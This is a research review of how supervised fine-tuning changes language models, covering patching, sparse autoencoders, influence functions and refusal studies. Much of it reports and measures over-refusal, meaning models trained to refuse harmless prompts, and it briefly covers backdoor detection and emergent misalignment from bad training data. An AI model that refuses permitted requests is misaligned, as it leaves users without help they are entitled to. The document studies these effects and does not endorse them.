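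Such a result doesn't show that layer 18 itself changed. Copying the residual stream at one layer also copies the work of all the layers before it. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, designed a test to separate earlier layers from later ones. It splits both models at the same layer and runs all four combinations of earlier and later halves. Let $Y(U, L)$ be the score of the fine-tuned model's preferred next token minus that of the base model's, with earlier layers from model $U$ and later layers from model $L$. With $B$ for base and $F$ for fine-tuned, the effects of swapping in the fine-tuned later layers are

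$$\Delta_B = Y(B,F) - Y(B,B), \qquad \Delta_F = Y(F,F) - Y(F,B).$$

If $\Delta_F$ is much larger than $\Delta_B$, the change in the later layers works mainly with input from the fine-tuned earlier layers.

The later layers' dependence on changes in the earlier layers varied between models. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the later layers raised the score difference by 3.43 when they followed the base model's earlier layers and by 3.28 when they followed their own, so they hardly depended on the earlier changes. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the averages were 0.76 and 2.44, which shows a much stronger dependence. These released models differ in data and training methods, so Zhou also ran a controlled SFT experiment with LoRA. Two training sets had identical answers in formats such as JSON and XML, but one requested the format in plain words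 and the other with an invented code. In all six pairs of runs, learning the codes made the later layers depend more on the earlier ones. Two models can therefore learn the same responses but differ in how much their later layers depend on earlier changes, and a study that patches only within the fine-tuned model would miss this difference.

### SAE features and crosscoders

Difference-in-means requires the researcher to know what to contrast. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest candidates that nobody thought to look for. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few items in a large dictionary:

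$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $z_j$, and $b$ is a constant. On any given input, most features have zero strength. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe earlier OpenAI work that first selected the features whose activations changed most after a problematic fine-tuning. This selection shows only a correlation. As Barez and colleagues explain in their survey, researchers then intervene on the selected features to find those that affect the behaviour. Random features can serve as a control. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steering with random features had a much weaker and less regular effect than steering with features linked to refusal.

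Even a clear difference between two models may come from the prompts instead of the training. Barez and colleagues describe a way to separate these causes by fine-tuning an SAE in stages. The procedure starts with an SAE trained on the base model, then adapts it to the base model on the fine-tuning data, to the fine-tuned model on the original data, and finally to the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning probably introduced the features that appear only in the final stage.

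A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes its input as the two models' activations for the same text, joined into a single vector. If a feature helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's half, fine-tuning appears to have added it. The paper suggests that this approach may be too indirect for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), because the change itself is what matters. An alternative is to train an SAE directly on the difference between the two activations.

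Crosscoders can also find new features where there are none. Barez and colleagues cite work by Dumas and colleagues that traced some of these false positives to the penalty used to keep features sparse. A better penalty helps, but rotation can still cause false positives. If fine-tuning turned the length direction in the toy model from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8), the crosscoder might learn a separate feature for each model, even though both represent length. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

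### Freezing parameters during training

The methods above examine finished models, whereas freezing intervenes in training. The researcher repeats the fine-tuning with the same data in the same order, but holds one group of parameters $g$, such as all the attention weights, at their base values. If $\theta_{-g}(D)$ denotes the resulting parameters, the effect on behaviour $B$ is

$$\Delta_{\text{freeze}} = B(\theta(D)) - B(\theta_{-g}(D)).$$

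If the answers no longer grow longer, the change required updates to that group under this training recipe. The researcher must also check that the model still learned its intended task, because freezing might have slowed all learning. If the model keeps the intended gain and avoids the unwanted change, the two sides of the trade-off can be separated. Freezing is therefore useful for studying factual recall, where new facts may overwrite weights that old facts depend on. Training only the chosen group tests whether updates there are enough to produce the change.

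If the change still appears when a group of parameters is frozen, training can produce it without updating that group. The original run may still have used the group, because the parameters that remain free can learn what the frozen ones would have learned. Resetting the group to its base values after the original run avoids this problem, but it combines base and fine-tuned weights that were never trained together.

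### Necessity, sufficiency and correlation

| Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Comparing activations, SAE features or crosscoder features | Correlation: the component differs between the models |
| Ablating a component of the fine-tuned model | Necessity of the component, whether or not fine-tuning changed it |
| Patching base activations into the fine-tuned model | Necessity of the change in those activations |
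| Patching fine-tuned activations into the base model | Sufficiency of that change, given the rest of the base model |
| Steering along a direction | Sufficiency of the added signal, perhaps by an unusual route |
| Freezing a parameter group | Necessity of updates to that group |
| Training only that group | Sufficiency of updates to that group |

Probing is a correlational test. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the length of the upcoming answer, from the model's activations. Its success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

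A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. It should be necessary, meaning that removing it weakens the behaviour, and sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it receives activations from a contrasting input. A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Barez and colleagues report that circuits rarely pass both while remaining small, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

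### Why a test can mislead

Redundancy can hide a component that matters. Suppose two attention heads each write 4 along the length direction and a later layer caps the total at 4. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so neither seems necessary, but removing both would eliminate the effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites a real case found by Prakash and colleagues, who call some refusal features "hydra" features because they stay dormant until an intervention suppresses earlier ones. So when patching an activation has no effect, the information may be both in that activation and elsewhere.

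Interventions can also put a model in a state that it never reaches on its own. If activations in the toy model always lie between 1 and 5 along the length direction, ablating to 0 tests how the later layers handle an unfamiliar input. *reward-lens* (2026) warns that all patching carries this risk, especially setting activations to zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results are sensitive to how patching is done, and recommends creating the contrasting prompt by swapping in other tokens so that it still reads as ordinary text. Patching between two models adds another risk, because they may encode the same information in different coordinates. Zhou checked for this by rotating one model's activations to match the other's. The average dependence on earlier layers barely changed (1.61 before, 1.62 after), which rules out a simple rotation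 as the explanation but does not show that the hybrid is a normal state for either model.

SAE features can mix meanings. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, several features received a label about harm on prompts from one dataset and a label about the model's limited abilities on prompts from another. Suppressing such a feature to study safety refusals could also change how the model responds when it cannot do a task, which is one reason to measure side effects.

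### Several explanations for one behaviour

Different explanations of how a model's components produce a behaviour can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, keeping them small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking for each of the two allowed combinations. They found many circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of what the neurons in a single circuit computed. They also tested two candidate algorithms by altering the network's internal values and comparing the results with each algorithm's predictions. Both algorithms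 matched perfectly, and each could be matched to more than one part of the network.

Nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a language model, so we don't know how far the problem extends there. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept several explanations as long as each predicts behaviour and supports successful interventions. This is harder to accept when the aim is to explain a change, because a search that returns one of many equally good circuits could return different ones before and after fine-tuning even if the computation stayed the same.

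*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) makes such a comparison for a much larger change than SFT, in which further training converted models from writing text left to right to filling in masked words in any order. For each model and task, the researchers kept the 1,000 connections with the highest attribution scores, which summarize the computation but are not a complete circuit. When the task was to name a later year than the one in the prompt, the overlap between the old and new connections was 29% in one model family and 5% in the other. For a puzzle that involved building an arithmetic expression to reach a target, it was 1% and 3%. These overlap figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much equally good circuits differ within one model. The average depth of the connections is better evidence of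 a real shift, since for the arithmetic puzzle it moved from about layer 17 to layer 5 in both families.

### Finding a component and changing the behaviour

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate each fact, they used a form of patching called causal tracing. They added noise to the tokens naming the subject, restored the original activations in a few neighbouring feed-forward layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one feed-forward weight matrix.

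Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between the tracing effect and edit success at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits. Across the layers they tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. This may be partly because ROME almost always worked. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But correlations were also near zero with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, the tracing effect was related to edit success, though the choice of layer still mattered far more.

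An edit may succeed by adding a strong new signal to the residual stream, which overrides the old fact wherever the model stores it. If so, repairing a fine-tuned model by changing one layer wouldn't show that the problem arose there. Three years later, Barez and colleagues still describe localisation as a standard first step in editing and steering. They add that a component with a strong causal effect may account for only a small part of the mechanism, so locating it does not explain how the model produces the behaviour.

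Two large research groups have moved away from seeking complete accounts of how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so reading their output reveals less. Another is a growing need to investigate particular cases of misbehaviour and to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

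## Which examples and which components change refusal?

The most detailed evidence from training data comes from Luo and colleagues, who used influence scores to choose examples, altered them and retrained the models. Most of their experiments concern abstention, and one extends the method to harmful requests. Models decline to answer in both cases, but *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate internal directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals on safety grounds. Steering along either direction generally made models refuse more prompts that they would otherwise have accepted. The abstention results therefore offer some evidence about safety refusal, but they may not carry over.

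### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

Luo and colleagues trained their four models on 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, an open SFT dataset. They took 300 questions with no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world, and paired each with a short abstaining reply. They then used EK-FAC to score every training example by its influence on the probability of those replies, and selected 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. In one top-ranked example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines because Alice is fictional. In one bottom-ranked example, the user asks whether two obscure musical works are similar, and the assistant compares them anyway.

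The researchers retrained each model from its base version after making one of four changes to the selected examples. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight in the loss, replaced their responses with stock abstentions, or replaced their responses with stock phrases of compliance such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

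Deletion and doubling had no reliable effect on abstention. Using other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting, however, moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and rewriting more examples generally moved it further. The table gives abstention recall after rewriting towards abstention, with precision (the share of the model's abstentions that were appropriate) in brackets.

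| Model | No change | Random examples | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% (66%) | 39% (66%) | 43% (63%) | 49% (62%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% (75%) | 48% (67%) | 56% (69%) | 63% (64%) |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% (73%) | 47% (72%) | 63% (66%) | 49% (72%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% (77%) | 50% (73%) | 60% (71%) | 63% (68%) |

Precision fell, so the models also abstained on more questions that they should have answered. But they had not learned to abstain everywhere. Their accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the unmodified models' accuracy, and the gains were largest on questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, the two kinds that Luo and colleagues had used to compute influence.

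In three of the four models, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples raised abstention most. The original responses may have trained the model to answer where it should have abstained, so that replacing them had the opposite effect. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the influence of the same prompts with the new responses, the influence of the bottom-ranked examples changed sign and shifted most. Gemma was the exception, possibly because its ranking differed. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of its bottom-ranked examples were among the top-ranked examples for each of the other models. The two OLMo models shared much more, with 42% of their top-ranked examples and 50% of their bottom-ranked ones in common. Examples chosen using the smallest model's ranking were also effective to rewrite for the other three, which could save much of the computation needed to estimate influence for large models.

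### What makes an example worth rewriting?

Luo and colleagues also tried choosing examples by an internal property. They trained a probe on separate data to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions and used its weights as an "unanswerability direction". Examples from both ends of the influence ranking lay further along this direction than the average training example but were not the most extreme.

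The researchers next rewrote the responses in the most extreme examples instead of the influence-selected ones. Making the responses compliant reduced abstention about as much as it had with the influence-selected examples, although the effect faded later in training. Making them abstain increased it only slightly, which Luo and colleagues suggest is because many of these examples already had abstaining responses.

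A simplified case shows why this matters for one kind of rewriting and not the other. Suppose a response consists of a single choice, with $y=1$ for abstaining and $y=0$ for answering, and the model abstains with probability $p$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score (logit) for abstaining is $p-y$. Rewriting the response therefore changes the gradient by

$$(p-y_{\text{new}})-(p-y_{\text{old}})=y_{\text{old}}-y_{\text{new}}.$$

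Replacing a response changes the gradient by 1 if only one of the old and new responses abstains, and by nothing if both abstain or both answer the question. The probe was trained to recognise unanswerable questions, so you can't tell from a high score whether the response already abstains. An influence score depends on both the question and the response, because the training gradient does.

This explanation suggests a method that takes less compute, which is to look for unanswerable questions that the responses answer anyway. Luo and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing examples for OLMo2-1B, including gradient size, training loss and random choice, but not this one. Influence scores may have done best largely because they find such mismatches. Ranking examples by the size of the influence score, ignoring its sign, was also among the two best methods for increasing abstention. The score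 seems better at finding examples that affect abstention than at predicting whether they increase or decrease it.

### The cost in over-refusal

For safety refusal, Luo and colleagues used OLMo2-7B and computed influence on refusals of 300 harmful prompts. They tested the retrained models on nine benchmarks, two of which appear below. One of these, WildJailbreak, contains harmful and benign versions of adversarial prompts, which are scored separately.

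| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak-Harmful | WildJailbreak-Benign | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.644 | 0.516 |
| Rewriting towards refusal | Top-ranked | 0.880 | 0.764 | 0.252 |
| Rewriting towards refusal | Bottom-ranked | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.368 |
| Rewriting towards refusal | Random | 0.795 | 0.684 | 0.504 |
| Rewriting towards compliance | Top-ranked | 0.334 | 0.288 | 0.252 |
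| Deletion | Top-ranked | 0.784 | 0.696 | 0.472 |
| Deletion | Random | 0.763 | 0.640 | 0.600 |

Rewriting the responses in the top-ranked examples as refusals made the model safer on WildJailbreak-Harmful but halved its XSTest score. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal. Rewriting 1,600 random examples, mostly with ordinary instructions, in the same way hardly changed either score. The choice of prompts therefore mattered more than the number of refusals added.

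The size of the trade-off is uncertain because two of the three scores are hard to interpret. Rewriting the top-ranked examples towards *compliance* also reduced the XSTest score to 0.252, which over-refusal cannot easily explain. XSTest includes 200 harmful prompts as well as 250 harmless ones, so a score covering both would fall if the model complied too readily. The stock phrases may also have taught the model to promise an answer without giving one. For WildJailbreak-Benign, Luo and colleagues label higher scores as better, but the score rose with refusal training and fell with compliance training, as a refusal rate would. If it is a refusal rate, the model went from refusing 64% of benign prompts to refusing 76%, which supports their interpretation.

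Deletion again had no clear effect. Deleting random examples changed XSTest results more than deleting the top-ranked ones, so differences of less than 0.1 may be noise. Deletion can have a larger effect, since other researchers have reduced refusal by filtering training data.

### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why the prompts matter so much. A harmful request usually contains harmless material, such as the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" in a request for help with a fake testimonial video. When training pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate these harmless parts, which they call refusal triggers, with refusing too. To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt without the harmful intent, and checked that GPT-4o would answer the result.

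They then fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B with little tendency to refuse, using a loss that balanced refusals of harmful prompts against answers to harmless ones:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the sanitised prompts. After training with $\alpha=0.2$, it refused 71%. The rate was almost the same for close paraphrases, but fell to 64% when GPT-4o could drop one element of the prompt and to 45% when it could drop several. With $\alpha=1$, the model was trained only on refusals and refused at least 96% of the prompts at every distance, so we can learn little about triggers in particular from that setting.

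Stronger evidence comes from changing the harmless data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a common SFT dataset, with 248 answered prompts built from the triggers. The model trained with the 248 prompts refused 21% of Koala prompts (ordinary user requests), compared with 57% for the model trained with Alpaca. It complied with 8.0% of harmful requests on SorryBench, compared with 1.4% for the Alpaca model, but this was still far below the 86% before training. The untrained model refused only 5% of Koala prompts, which contradicts the paper's description of refusals of harmless prompts as falling below their original level. Answered prompts worked best when they closely resembled the harmful ones. Koala refusals rose to 55% and 60% when the researchers built the harmless data from more distant versions of the triggers.

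Triggers do not explain all the refusals, however. The model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, although these resemble harmful requests much less than many Koala prompts do. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "inject" and "drop" are dangerous in some contexts and technical in others. This could explain the 99% refusal rate on database queries, but hardly the rate on maths. The model may have learned to refuse by default.

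The internal evidence for triggers is correlational. In a version of Llama 2, Xue and colleagues compared the activations for Koala prompts with those for the triggers, averaging similarity from layer 15 onward. Prompts that the model refused were closer to the triggers than prompts that it answered. But any two prompts that the model refuses may have similar activations in late layers because it is about to refuse both. Measuring the same similarity before fine-tuning would help separate cause from effect.

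### Over-refusal without refusal examples

The trigger account assumes that the training data contain refusals. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* tested models that learned safety without them. The loss trained these models to imitate responses to ordinary instructions and pushed their predictions away from harmful responses to harmful prompts. A comparison model trained on the same data, but with safe responses in place of the harmful ones. Both kinds of model refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts as they became safer, following roughly the same curve.

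This result is compatible with a broader version of the trigger account, in which harmless cues in the prompts could become tied to refusal even if no training response contains a refusal. A model that learns to avoid a harmful response must produce something else, and it has already learned the form of a refusal in pretraining. The examples ranked as most influential on this model's over-refusal would then have to be penalised harmful responses or ordinary examples, which a search only for refusals would miss.

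The paper also concludes that the training method makes little difference to the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found a large difference. It fine-tuned three base models on ordinary and safety-related prompts in three ways: plain SFT, SFT with a chain of reasoning before each safety decision, and ORPO, a form of preference training included here for comparison. Each cell gives the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, with the rate of compliance with harmful StrongREJECT requests in brackets.

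| Model | Before training | Plain SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO (preference training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% (66%) | 60% (34%) | 43% (7%) | 34% (1%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% (72%) | 36% (31%) | 1% (8%) | 32% (0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% (33%) | 62% (7%) | 24% (4%) | 32% (4%) |

On these two benchmarks, adding reasoning made every model safer and less prone to over-refusal than plain SFT did. But Nguyen and colleagues detected refusals of harmless prompts by matching set phrases, which may miss refusals worded differently after a chain of reasoning.

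They conclude that the training method, and not just the data, shapes how a model refuses. This distinction is doubtful for the two forms of SFT, because they use the same kind of loss and differ mainly in the text of the responses, which is part of the data. Comparing them is closer to a large experiment in rewriting responses. ORPO changes the loss, but it also needs rejected responses and used a different number of prompts.

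The models' internals also differed substantially. The refusal directions after plain SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama, patching showed that the most important component after plain SFT was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After SFT with reasoning, the most important component was feed-forward layer 31, which promoted refusal. The components that affect refusal can therefore change with how the training responses are written, even when the prompts stay much the same.

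### The geometry of false refusals

Liu and colleagues looked for the effect of repetitive safety data in the shape of the residual stream. They recorded the stream at the last token of each prompt in every layer, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. They estimated that about three directions were enough to describe the data, and compared the third between models. Their score is the absolute cosine similarity between this direction in a given model and the same direction in a reference model:

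$$\text{score}=|\,v_{\text{model}}\cdot v_{\text{reference}}\,|.$$

With a model trained without safety data as the reference, eleven versions of Llama-3.2-1B gave results that included the following.

| Safety data in the mix | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| False refusals | 63% | 74% | 79% | 84% | 86% | 81% | 97% |

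Across all eleven versions, the correlation between score and false refusals is about −0.94, but both also change with the share of safety data. Narrow training data in general do not seem to cause the shift. In a separate comparison, models trained on other single subjects scored above 0.98, while one trained only on safety data scored 0.84. The score cannot explain most of the false refusals, because they were already present without any safety data, when the score is 1 by definition.

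Liu and colleagues' follow-up experiment could have shown whether the geometry causes false refusals. They added a term to the training loss that acts on the middle layers, and the XSTest score of a small Llama model rose from 0.51 to 0.86 with no loss on general knowledge. The difficulty is that the paper's explanation and its formula conflict. According to the abstract, false refusals arise when variance becomes concentrated in a few directions, and the new term penalises this. The formula is

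$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VCL}}=-\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_d^2},$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is proportional to the variance along direction $j$. If the first $k$ directions hold 60% of the variance, the term is −0.6, and if they hold 80%, it is −0.8. Training favours the lower value, so the term rewards concentration. Shaping the middle layers evidently can reduce false refusals, but the result does not support the explanation in the abstract.

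### When fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite problem, making a model better at a task but more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) found that this happens even with harmless data. After LoRA fine-tuning on maths, medical questions or general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 33% to 40% of the harmful prompts on three benchmarks.

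To investigate, they took a small set of refusal directions from the original model and tracked four quantities during fine-tuning. *Alignment* is the cosine similarity between the activation for a harmful prompt and the part of it that lies along the refusal directions. *Projected strength* is the size of that part relative to its starting value. *Interference* is the proportion of a training update's length that falls along the refusal directions. *Drift* compares the original directions with those re-estimated from the fine-tuned model. If the columns of $B_0$ and $B_t$ contain the $k$ old and new directions,

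$$\text{drift}=1-\frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^\top B_t\rVert_*.$$

The double bars with an asterisk denote the sum of the matrix's singular values. With a single direction, drift is 1 minus the absolute cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, so a drift of 0.31 would mean an angle of about 46 degrees.

| Measure | Start | After standard fine-tuning | After RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
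| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Projected strength | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Compliance with harmful prompts | 7% | 41% | 12% |

The interference figures are far above chance. Asif and Amiri report coordinates for four directions, and a random update in Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream would have about 3% of its length along any four. An alignment of 0.91 means that 83% of the activation's squared length lies along a handful of directions, even though the stream must also carry everything else about the prompt. The directions may therefore include something common to most prompts, in which case part of the measured change has little to do with refusal.

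RefusalGuard is a training method that penalises changes along the refusal directions but not along others. As Asif and Amiri raised the penalty's strength from 0 to 0.5, with the rest of the method unchanged, compliance with harmful prompts fell from 41% to 7% and task performance fell from 0.781 to 0.749. This is better causal evidence than the measurements alone, because they intervened on the geometry. But they did not try penalising the same number of random directions, so part of the benefit may come from restricting change in general.

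They also did not test over-refusal. A method that preserves refusal may also preserve unnecessary refusals. Maskey and colleagues observe that mitigation methods tend to treat refusals of harmful and harmless requests as a single target, and that mechanistic studies focus on harmful requests.

### One refused question

A safety-tuned model may refuse a harmless question such as "How do I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill", and the accounts differ on what would change this. If Luo and colleagues' results carry over, deleting the training examples that most influence the refusal would probably change little, but replacing the responses in those examples with real answers should make the model more likely to answer. If the trigger account is right, the model will refuse less often when the question says "stop" instead of "kill", and training on a few answered prompts about killing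 processes will help more than training on thousands of unrelated instructions. If over-refusal can arise without refusal examples, removing every refusal from the training set won't be enough as long as training still discourages harmful answers.

Under Liu and colleagues' account, the refusal should become more likely as the share of safety data grows. But their score describes a whole model, so it cannot explain why the model refuses this question and answers another harmless one. Under Asif and Amiri's geometry, this question should strongly activate the refusal directions, and the model should answer it once those directions are ablated. Further fine-tuning on ordinary tasks should also make an answer more likely, but it should increase compliance with harmful requests too. Maskey and colleagues found that the internal pattern of over-refusal varies with the task, which suggests that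 over-refusal may use other directions. If it does, that prediction could fail.

None of these studies traces how a particular training example changes the network and how that change leads it to refuse a particular question, though *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses refusal as its test case for making that connection.

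## Where do verbosity and other habits of style come from?

No published study seems to have used influence functions to find the SFT examples that make a model's responses longer. The closest studies are about preferences for long answers, accuracy in reasoning, or other habits such as bold text and a reassuring tone. Their findings on formatting and tone are only indirect evidence about verbosity, because overusing bold and writing too much could have different origins.

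### Influence studies that come close to length

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, traced a preference for length in a reward model. A reward model scores responses, and preference training pushes a language model towards responses with high scores. They took 15,000 pairs of responses, each labelled with the one a person preferred, and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response was marked as preferred. They then ranked the pairs by how much each raised the reward model's loss on a separate set of pairs, in which the preferred responses were helpful and short.

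The ranking picked out the flipped pairs with an area under the ROC curve of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other scoring methods reached about 0.6. In the original data, human annotators judged 47 of the 100 top-ranked pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. However, none of the baselines that Min and colleagues describe simply compared the lengths of the two responses, which would be the obvious way to find such flips. Their result also comes from preference training, not SFT.

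*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to SFT data, but to study accuracy rather than style. It found that exploratory passages in long chains of thought consistently improved performance, although other researchers had regarded such passages as overthinking. If so, some of the examples that make a model wordy may also make it better at maths, and deleting them could make it worse.

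Gradient-based attribution methods might do well on style. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, lettered options and JSON, and compared the gradients. After correcting for noise, they found a cosine similarity near 0.4 between gradients from different benchmarks in the same type of format, and near 0 between gradients from the same benchmark in different types of format. The selection method LESS also favored examples whose format matched its target. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common among the examples LESS selected as in the whole pool.

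A gradient-based ranking should therefore find examples whose form resembles the target's, though an answer format is much cruder than a writing style. Kim and colleagues also measured plain gradient similarity, without the inverse Hessian used in influence functions. They cite work by Dai, Zhang and colleagues in which the size of LESS influence scores varied with response length. Any study of verbosity would have to control for length, since long examples could rank higher whatever their effect.

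### Filtering out seven habits

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, reported a broad test of whether attribution can find the sources of a model's habits. They started with the open model OLMo-3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT. Repeating the full SFT many times would have taken too much compute, so they trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64 (the inner dimension of its two thin matrices) on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's actual SFT data.

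They chose seven behaviours that were more common after SFT: using bold text and other structured formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. They tested each behaviour with 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

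The researchers then used four kinds of method to score every training example for each behaviour. The first was influence functions, computed with EK-FAC. The second was a probe, trained on the activations of synthetic responses, that scored how strongly an example resembled responses showing the behaviour. The third, adapted from earlier work, compared the shift that SFT caused in an example's activations with the shift on prompts that bring out the behaviour. The fourth was a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, that rated each example. For each method, the researchers removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the adapter and compared the result with a control in which examples were removed at random.

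Filtering rarely beat random removal for any behaviour except refusal. Filtering with the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also behaved like the mid-trained one on every other test, so the run had probably failed to produce an assistant. For the both-sides habit alone, the researchers also removed examples in successive steps, using the language-model judge to choose them. The habit declined as the data shrank, but it declined just as fast when they removed examples at random.

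The result for validating feelings is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The 2,500 removed examples could easily have included all of them, yet the retrained models told users that their feelings were valid just as often.

Rosser and Lee found that deleting every pair of asterisks that marks bold in the training data didn't reduce the share of answers containing bold either. But rewriting responses changed abstention in experiments by Luo and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that the OLMo data contain long reasoning traces, so the visible answer, where bold usually appears, may supply only a small part of the loss. Another is that the mid-trained model already used bold and needed stronger training to stop.

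The researchers also trained on only the coding problems in the data and, separately, on only the reasoning and science problems. All the habits of style appeared, although bold text and validation were less prominent. Refusal did not increase.

Refusal was different in the filtering tests too. Removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced refusal more than removing random examples did. To test the reverse effect, Rosser and Lee added the quarter of the full training set that these methods ranked highest for refusal to the coding-only set. Refusal returned, at a higher level than in the models trained without the top 10%.

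This appears to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that deletion had no reliable effect on refusal. But they deleted 2.5% of the data in their main experiments and always chose what to delete by EK-FAC score, whereas Rosser and Lee deleted at least 10% and had most success with other methods. Redundancy among the refusal examples could therefore explain the difference.

### A test with a known cause

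Filtering could fail because the methods cannot find the right examples. To check this, Rosser and Lee ran a positive control using emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged the resulting model's answers to be misaligned.

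| Method of removal | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0.00% |

The control matters because random removal cut misalignment by a quarter, even though it left the proportion of bad examples almost unchanged. The drop presumably happened because the model had less training. EK-FAC did only slightly better than random removal.

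EK-FAC also removed more bad examples than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. Each rate comes from 800 answers (100 to each of eight questions), so sampling chance alone would rarely produce a gap of six percentage points. The activation method may have found the more harmful examples among the bad ones. Or the two retraining runs may have differed by luck. There is only one reported rate per method, too few to rule this out. If the first explanation is right, counting how many planted examples a method finds, as many benchmarks do, is a poor measure of how well it finds causes.

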